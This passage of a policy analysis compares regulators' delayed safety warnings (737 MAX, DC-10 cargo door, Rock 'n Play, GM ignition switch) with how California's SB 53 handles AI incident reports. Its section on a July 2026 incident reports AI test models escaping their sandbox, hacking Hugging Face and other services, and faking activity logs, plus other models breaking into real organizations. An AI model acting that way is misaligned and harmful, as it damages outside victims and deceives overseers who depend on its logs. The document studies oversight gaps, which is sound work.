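Regulators would also have had to reject the FAA's judgment that the interim risk was acceptable. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own TARAM analysis was consistent with the FAA's conclusions. That agreement might have reassured other regulators, even if both analyses relied on the same optimistic view of pilots. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* quotes Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, as saying that TARAM "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

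There is little public evidence of how insurers reacted to the news about MCAS. The FAA's figures gave them no strong reason to act. If a crash cost them $500 million, one crash per 9,350 aircraft-years would add about $53,000 a year to the cost of insuring each aircraft. An insurer would have seen a serious problem only if it doubted the FAA's assumption that one crew in 100 would fail. If half of all crews failed, the extra cost would be about $2.7 million a year, enough to make an insurer insist on better training.

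If the FAA's estimate had been public, travelers could have avoided the MAX, and airlines might have responded to lost bookings. The estimated risk on any one flight was tiny, but headlines about a projected 15 crashes might still have frightened people. Coverage in July 2019 suggests that some newspapers would have predicted another crash, which went beyond what the FAA had calculated. Their prediction might still have been closer to the truth than the FAA's estimate if crews failed much more often than the agency assumed.

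Publishing the finding in December 2018 therefore probably would not have prevented the Ethiopian crash, but it was still worth trying. If publication had reduced the risk by a tenth, it would have saved half a life on average under the FAA's assumptions, or about five lives if one crew in ten failed. The FAA had to weigh this against the chance that publication would cause needless alarm and make its engineers less candid in future.

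The most useful figure to publish would have been the assumed failure rate of one crew in 100. An airline or regulator with a suitable simulator could have tested that rate, while outsiders could do little to check a forecast of 15 crashes over several decades.

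## Checking whether the FAA case is typical: other regulators that held warnings

The 737 MAX case alone cannot show how often regulators delay warnings, or whether the FAA's reasons were unusual. Official inquiries have examined three other American cases in enough detail to compare: the cargo door of the DC-10 airliner, the Rock 'n Play baby sleeper and the ignition switch in General Motors (GM) cars.

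| Product | Warning the regulator had | First effective step | Delay | Main obstacle | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 cargo door | June 1972: a door blew off over Canada | March 1974: the FAA issued a binding order | 21 months | An informal agreement with the manufacturer | 346 in one crash |
| Rock 'n Play | February 2018: staff counted 17 deaths | April 2019: a public alert named the product | 14 months | Limits on disclosure, and doubt about the cause | More than 50 in ten years |
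| GM ignition switch | November 2007: a panel considered an investigation | February 2014: GM reported the defect | Six years | Misunderstanding of air bags, and too few trained staff | 114 approved claims by June 2015 |

The starting dates are debatable. Regulators knew of deaths in the sleeper by 2012 and had complaints about the ignition switch from 2003, so those delays could be counted as about seven and 11 years. The death totals for the sleeper and the cars include people who died before the delays in the table began.

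### The DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew off near Windsor, Ontario, at almost 12,000 feet. The latches had not fully closed, although the warning light in the cockpit had gone out. Air rushed out of the hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin above broke the floor, damaging control cables that ran through it. The pilots steered with the engines and landed, and all 67 people aboard survived.

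According to the FAA's own account, the agency then wrote an emergency airworthiness directive but did not release it. McDonnell Douglas, which made the DC-10, proposed to correct the door through service bulletins, which airlines have no legal duty to follow. John Shaffer, then head of the FAA, settled the matter by telephone with Jackson McGowan of the company. In a film shown on *Air Safety*, a 1976 television program from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Shaffer recalled that they knew what the problem was and expected every aircraft to have the fix by that Friday evening.

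In July 1972 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, asked the FAA to require a door that could not look locked unless its locking pins were engaged. It also asked for vents to protect the floor. By October 1973 McDonnell Douglas had a new locking mechanism that met the first request, but the FAA had still not required any change to the door, according to the NTSB's letter to the agency, *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974).

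On 3 March 1974, the same door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 soon after it left Paris. The floor was carrying more weight than in the Windsor incident, and it collapsed and cut the control cables. The aircraft crashed 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people aboard, the same number as in the two MAX crashes combined. Three days later, the FAA issued its first binding order on the door.

A directive in 1972 might not have saved the passengers. According to the aircraft's records, McDonnell Douglas had fitted a support plate to stop anyone from forcing the handle, but investigators found no plate on the door. The FAA considers it unclear whether a directive would have worked. But the 1974 order also required a member of the flight crew to check each cargo door before every flight, and that check did not depend on the records being accurate. The crew could still have missed a fault, because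 the pins were hard to see through the door's small viewing window, even with a flashlight. If the FAA had issued the same order in 1972, the passengers would have had a better chance of surviving.

The French commission that investigated the Paris crash criticized the FAA for leaving the changes voluntary and for failing to alert the people concerned. An airworthiness directive would have set a deadline, and foreign governments would have heard of it through their embassies. The commission recommended using directives whenever safety was at serious risk, "whatever the financial repercussions".

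Members of Congress blamed the FAA's closeness to the industry. McDonnell Douglas was competing with Boeing and Lockheed to sell large airliners, and Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* suggested that the company may have wanted to avoid bad publicity for a fairly new aircraft. Shaffer may have had less cynical reasons. He maintained that a service bulletin was as effective as a directive, and a company that agrees to a repair may start sooner than one fighting an order. But the agreement gave the FAA no deadline to enforce if the company or an airline failed to finish the work.

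After the Paris crash, the FAA's new head promised to use directives for every design change that corrected an unsafe condition, according to the aviation website aiREFORM. The FAA did issue a directive within nine days of the Lion Air crash. But it was slower to apply the lesson of Paris to other aircraft, and did not review the cargo doors of other airliners until 1989, after a door tore off a United Airlines Boeing 747 and nine passengers were lost at sea. The NTSB blamed that accident partly on Boeing and the FAA for acting too slowly after a similar failure on another 747 in 1987.

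### The Rock 'n Play sleeper

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees thousands of types of household product in the United States, including most baby products. Before the agency releases information that would identify a manufacturer, section 6(b) of its governing law requires it to show the company a summary and allow time for comment, normally 15 days. The CPSC must also make sure the information is accurate and fair, and the company can sue to block its release.

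The limits are tighter when a company itself reports a possible defect. The CPSC can then release the company's information only if the agency has sued the company, accepted its plan to fix the problem, received its permission, or published a finding that public health and safety require disclosure.

Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play in 2009. It held a baby at a 30-degree angle, although pediatricians advised parents to put babies to sleep flat on their backs. In 2010 the CPSC proposed to limit the angle of infant sleep products to five degrees, but it exempted inclined sleepers after Fisher-Price objected. The main account of what followed is the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a staff report based on company documents and interviews.

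In February 2018, CPSC staff preparing a briefing for the agency's commissioners found that they had reports of 17 deaths in the Rock 'n Play. "Holy cow! We need to discuss this," the deputy director of compliance wrote. That May, the agency warned parents that babies had died in inclined sleepers and urged them to use the restraints. Because of section 6(b), the warning did not mention Fisher-Price or the Rock 'n Play, which stayed on sale.

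Part of the delay was scientific, because babies also die in cribs and a count of deaths could not show that the sleeper had caused them. Fisher-Price's consultants calculated that babies were less likely to die in a Rock 'n Play than in a crib. CPSC officials rejected the comparison because it was based on crib sales, and many families use inherited or secondhand cribs. Undercounting the cribs in use would have made cribs look more dangerous than they were.

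The CPSC then paid $248,000 for a study of how babies move on an incline. Its compliance director, Robert Kaye, told the committee that neither the agency nor Fisher-Price's parent company, Mattel, had ever looked into whether the design affected a baby's ability to roll over. The researchers concluded that a baby who rolled face down in an inclined sleeper would tire faster than on a flat surface and could suffocate.

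The public learned of the danger partly by accident. In early 2019 the CPSC sent injury data to the magazine Consumer Reports and mistakenly included product and manufacturer names. The magazine linked at least 29 deaths to the Rock 'n Play and asked the agency for comment on 1 April. The same day, the CPSC told Fisher-Price it was about to issue a warning and gave the company 24 hours to respond instead of 15 days. The warning came out on 5 April, and Fisher-Price recalled all 4.7 million sleepers a week later.

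The committee's staff concluded that without this mistake the sleeper might still have been on sale in 2021. Kaye told the committee that early results from the study and reports of more deaths also led to the agency's sudden action. The timing suggests that the data release was decisive in April, but the CPSC might well have acted later that year on the study alone.

The episode also shows that section 6(b) did not completely prevent the CPSC from naming a product, since the agency did so within four days once it treated the danger as urgent. Naming it would have been harder in February 2018, when the agency might have had to defend the warning in court without the study. The law's main effect was to raise the amount of evidence the CPSC needed before it could publicly name a product. The committee's staff wanted Congress to repeal section 6(b), so they had reason to emphasize the law more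 than the agency's own caution.

### The GM ignition switch

In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other GM models, a knock from the driver's knee could turn the ignition key out of the "run" position. The engine would then stop, and the car would lose its power steering, power brakes and air bags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can require recalls of unsafe vehicles, received complaints about the ignition switch from 2003 onward. It also had reports of crashes in which air bags had failed to inflate, but its staff did not connect the two problems.

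In February 2007, a Wisconsin State Patrol trooper investigating a fatal Cobalt crash noted that the ignition switch appeared to have been in the "accessory" position, which would have kept the air bags from inflating. The trooper also found five complaints on NHTSA's public website of Cobalts switching off while moving. GM gave the trooper's report to NHTSA that June. Two employees reviewed it, but neither noted this explanation, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle* (2015). Investigators working for NHTSA raised the same possibility in a separate study of the crash, but the agency's defects office did not review that study.

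In September 2007 a NHTSA employee proposed an investigation of the air bags, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. Safety Research & Strategies' *GM and NHTSA's "Magic Formula"* quotes an internal document in which the employee's division reported a pattern of failures "that does not exist in their peers" (comparable cars). An air bag investigator at the agency disagreed because the complaint rate, by the investigator's calculation, was about the same as for other models. In November a panel turned down the proposal without recording why. Staff later told the inspector general that the panel had attributed the failures to drivers not wearing seat belts and cars leaving the road.

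The complaint rate was a poor test. The employee who first read the complaints estimated that 50 to 75 percent of them named the wrong part of the car. GM was also inconsistent in its own reports, filing one description of the switch problem under engine cooling, another under electrical faults, and a service bulletin about it under steering.

One senior official thought NHTSA should "jump on" the proposal and quickly learn as much as it could. The office asked the employee who had written it to monitor the problem, but that employee left in 2008 and nobody took over. Another employee suggested reopening the question in 2010, then dropped the idea because complaints were declining. In 2012 GM began sending documents in a newer Word format that NHTSA's software could not read. The inspector general identified 13 reports from the next two years that may have concerned the switch. NHTSA staff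 had read one of them before the recall.

The office was also understaffed. In 2014, one employee initially screened all complaints, about 330 each working day, while spending half the day on other duties. In a four-hour half day, that leaves less than 45 seconds per complaint. The employee set aside about 90 percent of them, and eight colleagues looked more closely at the rest. Three employees who analyzed air bag incidents had no training in air bags.

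Two people read the trooper's report, so more staff would not have been enough. NHTSA officials admitted that they had been unsure when the air bags should inflate. They explained the crashes with an untested assumption about how a safety system worked, much as the FAA relied on an untested assumption about pilots in 2018.

An investigation in 2007 might have missed the ignition switch, because the proposal was about air bags, but it would have made NHTSA more likely to demand GM's internal records. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) holds both GM and the agency responsible. The inspector general did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it knew.

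### Regulators that acted early

In 2011, eight years before the American recall, Canada's government barred Fisher-Price from marketing the Rock 'n Play as a sleeper, and the company stopped selling it there, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform. The earliest death report that the committee describes reached Fisher-Price more than a year later. Canada's decision cost the company sales and denied some parents a product they wanted. In Fisher-Price's American market research, new mothers were less interested in the same product when it was called a "soother".

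The CPSC moved faster in 2021 with the Tread+, a treadmill made by Peloton. On 17 April, a month after the company disclosed that a child had died, the agency, which knew of 39 incidents, publicly urged families with small children to stop using the machine. Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" but recalled about 125,000 treadmills 18 days later and apologized for its first response. The company expected to lose about $165 million in sales. If the CPSC had been wrong about the danger, Peloton could have lost much of that needlessly, which is the kind of harm section 6(b) is meant to prevent.

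Early action can also be cheap and attract little notice. In 2003 the FAA found that insulation blankets in some Boeing 767s could block airflow if the cargo hold suddenly lost pressure, and that the floor might then break, as it had on the DC-10. It ordered airlines to fit new blankets, a change that affected about 739 aircraft worldwide. The FAA's account mentions no 767 crash from this cause.

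### Why regulators wait

The economist Milton Friedman gave a well-known explanation for regulators' caution in a 1973 Newsweek column about the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. He argued that officials have more to fear from approving a drug too soon than from waiting too long, because the victims of a harmful drug will appear in the newspapers, while the people who would have been saved by a good drug will never know that its delay harmed them.

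The same incentive favors leaving a dangerous product in use over recalling or grounding it. A manufacturer hurt by a false alarm knows its losses at once and can complain to Congress or sue, while a driver hurt by an uninvestigated fault may blame bad luck. The regulator is blamed for inaction only if a pattern becomes public, perhaps after the officials involved have left. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued more generally in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians try harder to avoid blame than to earn credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains.

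The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found signs of this at NHTSA. A manager there feared that NHTSA's investigations office would lose credibility with manufacturers if it repeatedly opened investigations that did not end in a recall. About 70 percent of its investigations in 2011 and 2012 led to a recall. An office could reach 100 percent by investigating only the defects it was already sure of, so a high rate is not necessarily a sign of good work.

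NHTSA also required more evidence to open an investigation than it needed to force a recall. Its lawyers said that to force a recall, the agency had to show a defect's severity and either its frequency or its cause. But the head of the division that proposed investigations wanted all three before proposing one. The director of the defects office disagreed that the cause was necessary, and staff had no detailed guidance.

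Employees adapted to what they expected their managers to approve. Three of the eight who screened complaints in depth were reluctant to propose an investigation if managers had rejected a similar one. One did not report a defect that made hoods fly open on the road, because earlier proposals about hood latches had led to nothing. If this is common, managers who reject many warnings will see fewer in future and may conclude there is less to worry about.

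These interviews cover one office after a scandal, when employees had reason to blame their managers. Fear of blame explains the CPSC's caution reasonably well, since a company could take the agency to court, but it explains the GM case less well. The staff who read the trooper's report seem to have misunderstood it, so they would have had no reason to fear blame for ignoring a danger.

### The warnings that nobody hears about

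Congress and inspectors general usually investigate a regulator after people have died. They then search its files for warnings, and in a large agency they will often find some. The warnings about the MAX, the DC-10 and the GM switch all became known this way, so these cases cannot show what share of warnings regulators fail to act on.

Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 serious warnings, acts in time on 900 and lets 100 stall. If each stalled warning has a 3 percent chance of ending in disaster before someone fixes the fault, the public will hear of about three disasters. If another regulator let 500 stall, the public would hear of about 15. Each disaster would look much the same for both regulators, because people would have died from a fault the agency knew about. Only the number of disasters would differ, and that also depends on how dangerous the products are.

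Successes are even harder to count. Few people have heard of the 767's insulation blankets, for example, because the FAA acted before anyone died. NHTSA told the Senate in 2014 that its work on defects had led to thousands of recalls. This is a fair defense against the charge that it generally ignored danger, but some of those recalls may have come years late.

Harm can also go unnoticed when it is spread out. An airliner crash is on the news within hours, but the deaths in the Rock 'n Play happened one family at a time over several years. The total might have stayed unknown for longer without the CPSC's mistake with the data. Some deaths became public only when Congress held a hearing two years after the recall, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Oversight Hearing Reveals Previously Unknown Infant Deaths in Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play* (2021).

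A better estimate would have to start from all the warnings an agency received, whatever happened afterwards. Among these inquiries, the inspector general's count of NHTSA's 2013 proposals to investigate cars and other light vehicles comes closest. The agency did not open an investigation for 32 of the 56 proposals, and it had no written reason for 18 of those decisions. Many of the 32 may have been false alarms. To find out, someone would have to check in how many of these cases the manufacturer later recalled the vehicle for the same fault, and how many people had been hurt by then.

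## Following a confidential AI incident report through an agency

Nobody outside government can yet count the AI warnings that agencies have received in the way the inspector general counted NHTSA's investigation proposals. California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to report incidents, took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state has not disclosed how many reports it has received. But the law sets out what should happen to a report at each step. An incident in July 2026 also showed how officials learn of a serious event that a developer may have no duty to report.

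### What a developer must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers companies that train "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must report four kinds of critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

| Event | Must it already have caused harm? |
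|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changing or stealing them | Yes: death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk that becomes reality | Yes |
| Loss of control of a model | Yes: death or bodily injury |
| A model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring | No, but it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and tests designed to elicit such deception do not count |

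A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

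A thief could therefore copy a model's weights without triggering a report, as long as nobody was hurt. Only the deception category can produce a warning before any harm occurs. It is also the hardest category to apply, because the developer has to judge what the model was doing and how much that behavior increases the danger. The category is easy to overlook as well. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing that August, described the law as covering incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and left out deception.

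The developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority can be the police or another public safety agency instead of Cal OES, although National Law Review describes the rule as a shorter deadline for notifying Cal OES. Cal OES could therefore learn of the most urgent incidents two weeks after another agency does.

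The report can be very short. Cal OES must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

### What Cal OES must do with a report

Cal OES must "review" every report from a developer and may review those from the public. The law does not define "review", set a deadline or require a written conclusion. An official who read a report carefully and filed it would arguably have complied. The FAA's procedure required more, since its engineers had to estimate the risk and propose a remedy to a board.

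After the review, Cal OES "may transmit" the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it doesn't have to, although CalMatters (2025) wrote that legislators and the governor would receive the reports. Before sending a report, Cal OES must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The attorney general can also forward reports, but the reporting section doesn't require Cal OES to give the attorney general a copy.

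The reporting section of SB 53, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces in full, does not let Cal OES order a developer to withdraw, restrict or change a model. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but a developer that promptly reported a dangerous model would have complied with the reporting rules. The attorney general would then need to show another violation, such as a large developer breaking the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish and follow.

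The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request, because SB 53 exempts them from the California Public Records Act. Cal OES must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The first yearly report is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's register of agency reports lists the Legislature as the recipient.

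The exemption covers what developers and their employees submit. It does not mention analysis that Cal OES writes itself, as the FAA did in its December 2018 document. If Cal OES estimated the danger from a reported fault, it would need another legal ground to refuse a request for the estimate. It might well find one, but it could also publish its conclusion without the company's secrets.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send Cal OES summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, so they resemble the FAA's analysis more closely than the incident reports do. But Cal OES is even less likely to share them outside the office, because it must restrict them to staff with a "specific need to know" and the clause that lets it forward incident reports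 does not mention them. A strict need-to-know rule could leave different groups each with only part of the information, as happened at the FAA, although it also protects details that would help an attacker.

### Who reads the reports

Cal OES is large, but most of its work has nothing to do with AI. The governor proposed $3 billion and 1,914 positions for it in 2026–27, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). Most of the money is for special programs and grants. The office's other divisions deal with matters such as disaster recovery, emergency communications and earthquakes. It is unclear how many employees handle AI reports.

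Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes a secure portal through which developers and members of the public submit reports. The portal belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which shares information about cyber threats and coordinates the response to attacks. The center's staff should be well placed to understand a report about hacking, but they may be less prepared to judge whether a model deceived its developer or whether a developer's evidence about biological weapons is convincing.

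The office has been recruiting people who know the subject. Michael Chen, who co-wrote a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, has since moved to Cal OES. But on 10 August 2026, more than seven months after the law took effect, the official responsible for the cybersecurity center told legislators that it was still establishing standard procedures for responding to reports. In November, the Carnegie report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), listed how to sort incident information by urgency among the choices California faced at the start of implementation. Before SB 53 took effect, Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the state-commissioned report that shaped it, told CalMatters that the law's success would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources.

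### New York, the European Union and the federal government

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to match California's law more closely. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), New York, California and Illinois now define a critical safety incident identically, so an incident that falls outside the definition in one state falls outside it in all three. New York's reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours. Hochul announced that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee developers and report every year. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no record yet.

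The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Serious incidents include serious harm to people's health, property or the environment, without California's thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, they file a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). They must describe the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. They must also check outside sources, such as news reports and research papers, for incidents.

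The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, which is the closest equivalent in these laws to grounding an aircraft. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the Act also lets European authorities share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. Under such an agreement, an American agency could learn of an American company's incident from European authorities. The public would not normally see the report in Europe or the United States.

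Much less is known about the US federal system. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The federal government can therefore stop a model in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell who reads the test results, which results would count as alarming, or whether developers must report incidents afterwards.

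| | First report due | Recipient | Can the recipient stop a model? | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent risk | Cal OES, or another authority in urgent cases | No | An anonymized yearly summary |
| New York | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No known power | A yearly report |
| European Union | 2 to 15 days under the code | The AI Office | Yes, within the EU | No routine release of reports |
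| US government | No known duty | Unclear | Yes, as it showed in June 2026 | Nothing so far |

### How officials learned of the July 2026 break-in

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. It disclosed the attack in a blog post on 16 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing some days after Hugging Face had stopped it, and announced this on 21 July.

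An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, but it is unclear which ones or when. The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*), and the FBI declined to comment that day (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). OpenAI later told California legislators that it had begun sharing lessons about safe testing with the American and British government institutes that evaluate AI.

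The best evidence of what Cal OES knew is the hearing on 10 August, available in CalMatters' automatic transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Jonathan Snow, the deputy director responsible for the cybersecurity center, said that information about this and similar incidents had come from voluntary public disclosure, not from any reporting obligation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether any reports had reached the portal. Snow gave no number, but replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents and that OpenAI's "did not meet the threshold". Bauer-Kahan had said earlier that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

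A year without a single report to the portal would not prove that developers were breaking the law. Three of the four categories require harm, so it might mean only that no model had caused harm that qualified. The first yearly summary may help, but it is only required to cover incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so it could leave out a report still waiting for review in December.

Snow's view of the threshold was plausible but open to dispute. The break-in caused no known injury or damage on the required scale, so only the deception category could apply. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the law's wording supports them. The exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception against the developer, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability. In July they wrote that it was unclear whether the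 models had deceived OpenAI, because nobody had reported whether the models tried to hide what they were doing.

In late August, the AI research nonprofit METR reported that the models had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. This considerably strengthens the case for deception. It is still debatable whether the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest condition to meet. Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to cover all security breaches at AI developers. That statement is true but does not explain how the office applied the deception category or whether it reconsidered after METR's findings.

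Even if the law had required a report, it would have added little to what people already knew. Suppose OpenAI discovered the incident on 21 July, the latest possible date. Its report would have been due on 5 August, 15 days after the public announcement, and could have been a single paragraph. OpenAI disclosed much of the detail later:

- In late August it published its own investigation, which found that there had been warning signs weeks before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
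- It also reported that the models had accessed accounts on four outside services, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*.
- On 25 September, DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*, reported a further disclosure.

SB 53 would have made it optional to add anything discovered after the first report, while a signatory to the European code would have to send updates. Bauer-Kahan told Snow that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

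Publicity also led to the discovery of other incidents. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, testified that the company searched about 141,000 of its own test logs because of what OpenAI had found. It found three cases where its models had broken into the systems of real organizations. One of them was not a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about such models. If news of the July break-in had gone only to Cal OES, Anthropic might not have known to look.

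Prosecutors took the strongest public action, and they did not need a report to begin. Stan (2026) reported on 4 August, in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, that 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena later that month, and California's did too, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. California sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's announcement, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the break-in, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). By then OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

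The public still doesn't fully know what OpenAI's managers knew before the break-in, or what the FAA's managers knew before the second 737 MAX crash. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but it gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access only to records from 26 June to 13 July. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and corrected the problem. A subpoena or a lawsuit may produce the remaining records, but either would take time.

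The July incident is good evidence that reporting laws can miss serious events, but it reveals little about stalled reports because there is no sign that any report entered the state's confidential system. Conditions also favored disclosure, since the victim was a technology company that could detect the attack and chose to write about it. OpenAI's announcement followed five days later. As KQED noted, other developers' silence does not show that they have had no similar incidents.

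### The FAA's dates on SB 53's schedule

The 737 MAX can serve as a test of what would happen under SB 53 to a report that did qualify. Suppose that Boeing was an AI developer, the MAX was its model, and an office with the duties of Cal OES took the place of the FAA. The Lion Air crash would clearly count as a critical safety incident, since 189 people died after the crew lost control of the aircraft. Suppose also that Boeing discovered the incident on the day of the crash, and that yearly summaries were already due each January.

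| Date | Step under SB 53 | What the public would learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | The Lion Air crash starts the clock | Nothing beyond the news of the crash |
| 30 October 2018 | Deadline for an urgent notice, if there is an imminent risk of death | Nothing |
| 13 November 2018 | Deadline for the report to the state | Nothing |
| 3 December 2018 | The risk analysis is ready, and the company may amend its report | Nothing |
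| 1 January 2019 | Yearly summary | At most, an anonymized and aggregated entry |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashes | |
| 1 January 2020 | Next yearly summary | Anonymized information about incidents reviewed during 2019 |

The public would have learned almost nothing from the reporting system before the second crash on 10 March 2019. The January summary would have come out 68 days earlier, but it might have recorded only that one company had lost control of one product and that people had died. It would not have had to include the estimate of 15 more crashes, the expected date of the new software or the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly.

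Even that entry would have depended on a quick review, because Cal OES would have had 49 days between the report's deadline and the January summary. If the state's review had gone as slowly as the FAA's unfinished review of MCAS, the incident would not have appeared until the January 2020 summary, after the House committee had released the December analysis.

The 24-hour rule might not have helped either. A company using the FAA's figures would have put the chance of another crash before July at a few percent, and could have argued in good faith that this was not an "imminent" risk.

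SB 53 does not clearly cover the December analysis. The analysis was not an incident and did not concern a company's internal use of its product, so it would not have belonged in the quarterly summaries. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model. For the MAX, the equivalent would have been the release of the corrected software, so the public might have learned how dangerous the old version was only when the new one replaced it.

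Pilots and the public actually learned more than this schedule would have required. The FAA published its November directive nine days after the Lion Air crash, naming the aircraft, the failure and the steps crews should take. SB 53 requires no comparable warning to the people who use a dangerous model or might be hurt by it.

One advantage of the schedule over what happened in 2018 is its written route to legislators. If Boeing had added the analysis to its report in early December and the state had forwarded it at once, legislators would have had about three months to ask questions before the second crash. DeFazio and Larsen had only 24 days after their briefing. But the law doesn't require the company to add such an analysis or the agency to forward the report at once.

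Under the European code, the regulator would have learned more. The code allows ten days to report an incident involving a death. Even if the company had sent its first report on the last permitted day, 8 November, it would have had to send updates on 6 December, 3 January, 31 January and 28 February. To describe the root cause honestly in the first update, the company would have had to explain why one faulty sensor could push the nose down repeatedly. The AI Office could then have asked how well pilots were expected to cope. None of the four updates would have gone to the public.

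### Where the comparison fails

The FAA could ground the 737 MAX, so a stalled report there meant that the agency was not using its powers. Cal OES can only tell someone else about a dangerous model. It could read a report promptly and understand it correctly, and the report could still lead to nothing unless the office found another authority willing to act. The threat of a $1 million fine may not move a developer much, since that is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue at which a company counts as large under SB 53.

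Some of the differences favor AI. The FAA had certified the MAX, but Cal OES did not approve the models it hears about, so its staff have no earlier decision to defend. A developer can also correct a fault much faster than an aircraft manufacturer. OpenAI told the August hearing that it had stopped the tests and deactivated the prototype involved once it discovered the activity. Fixing the MAX required new software, regulators' approval and installation by airlines around the world. People may therefore be less likely to remain exposed to a known fault for months with AI. This does not apply to models whose weights anyone can download. Gleason, a cybersecurity researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told the same hearing that developers cannot monitor or withdraw these models after release.

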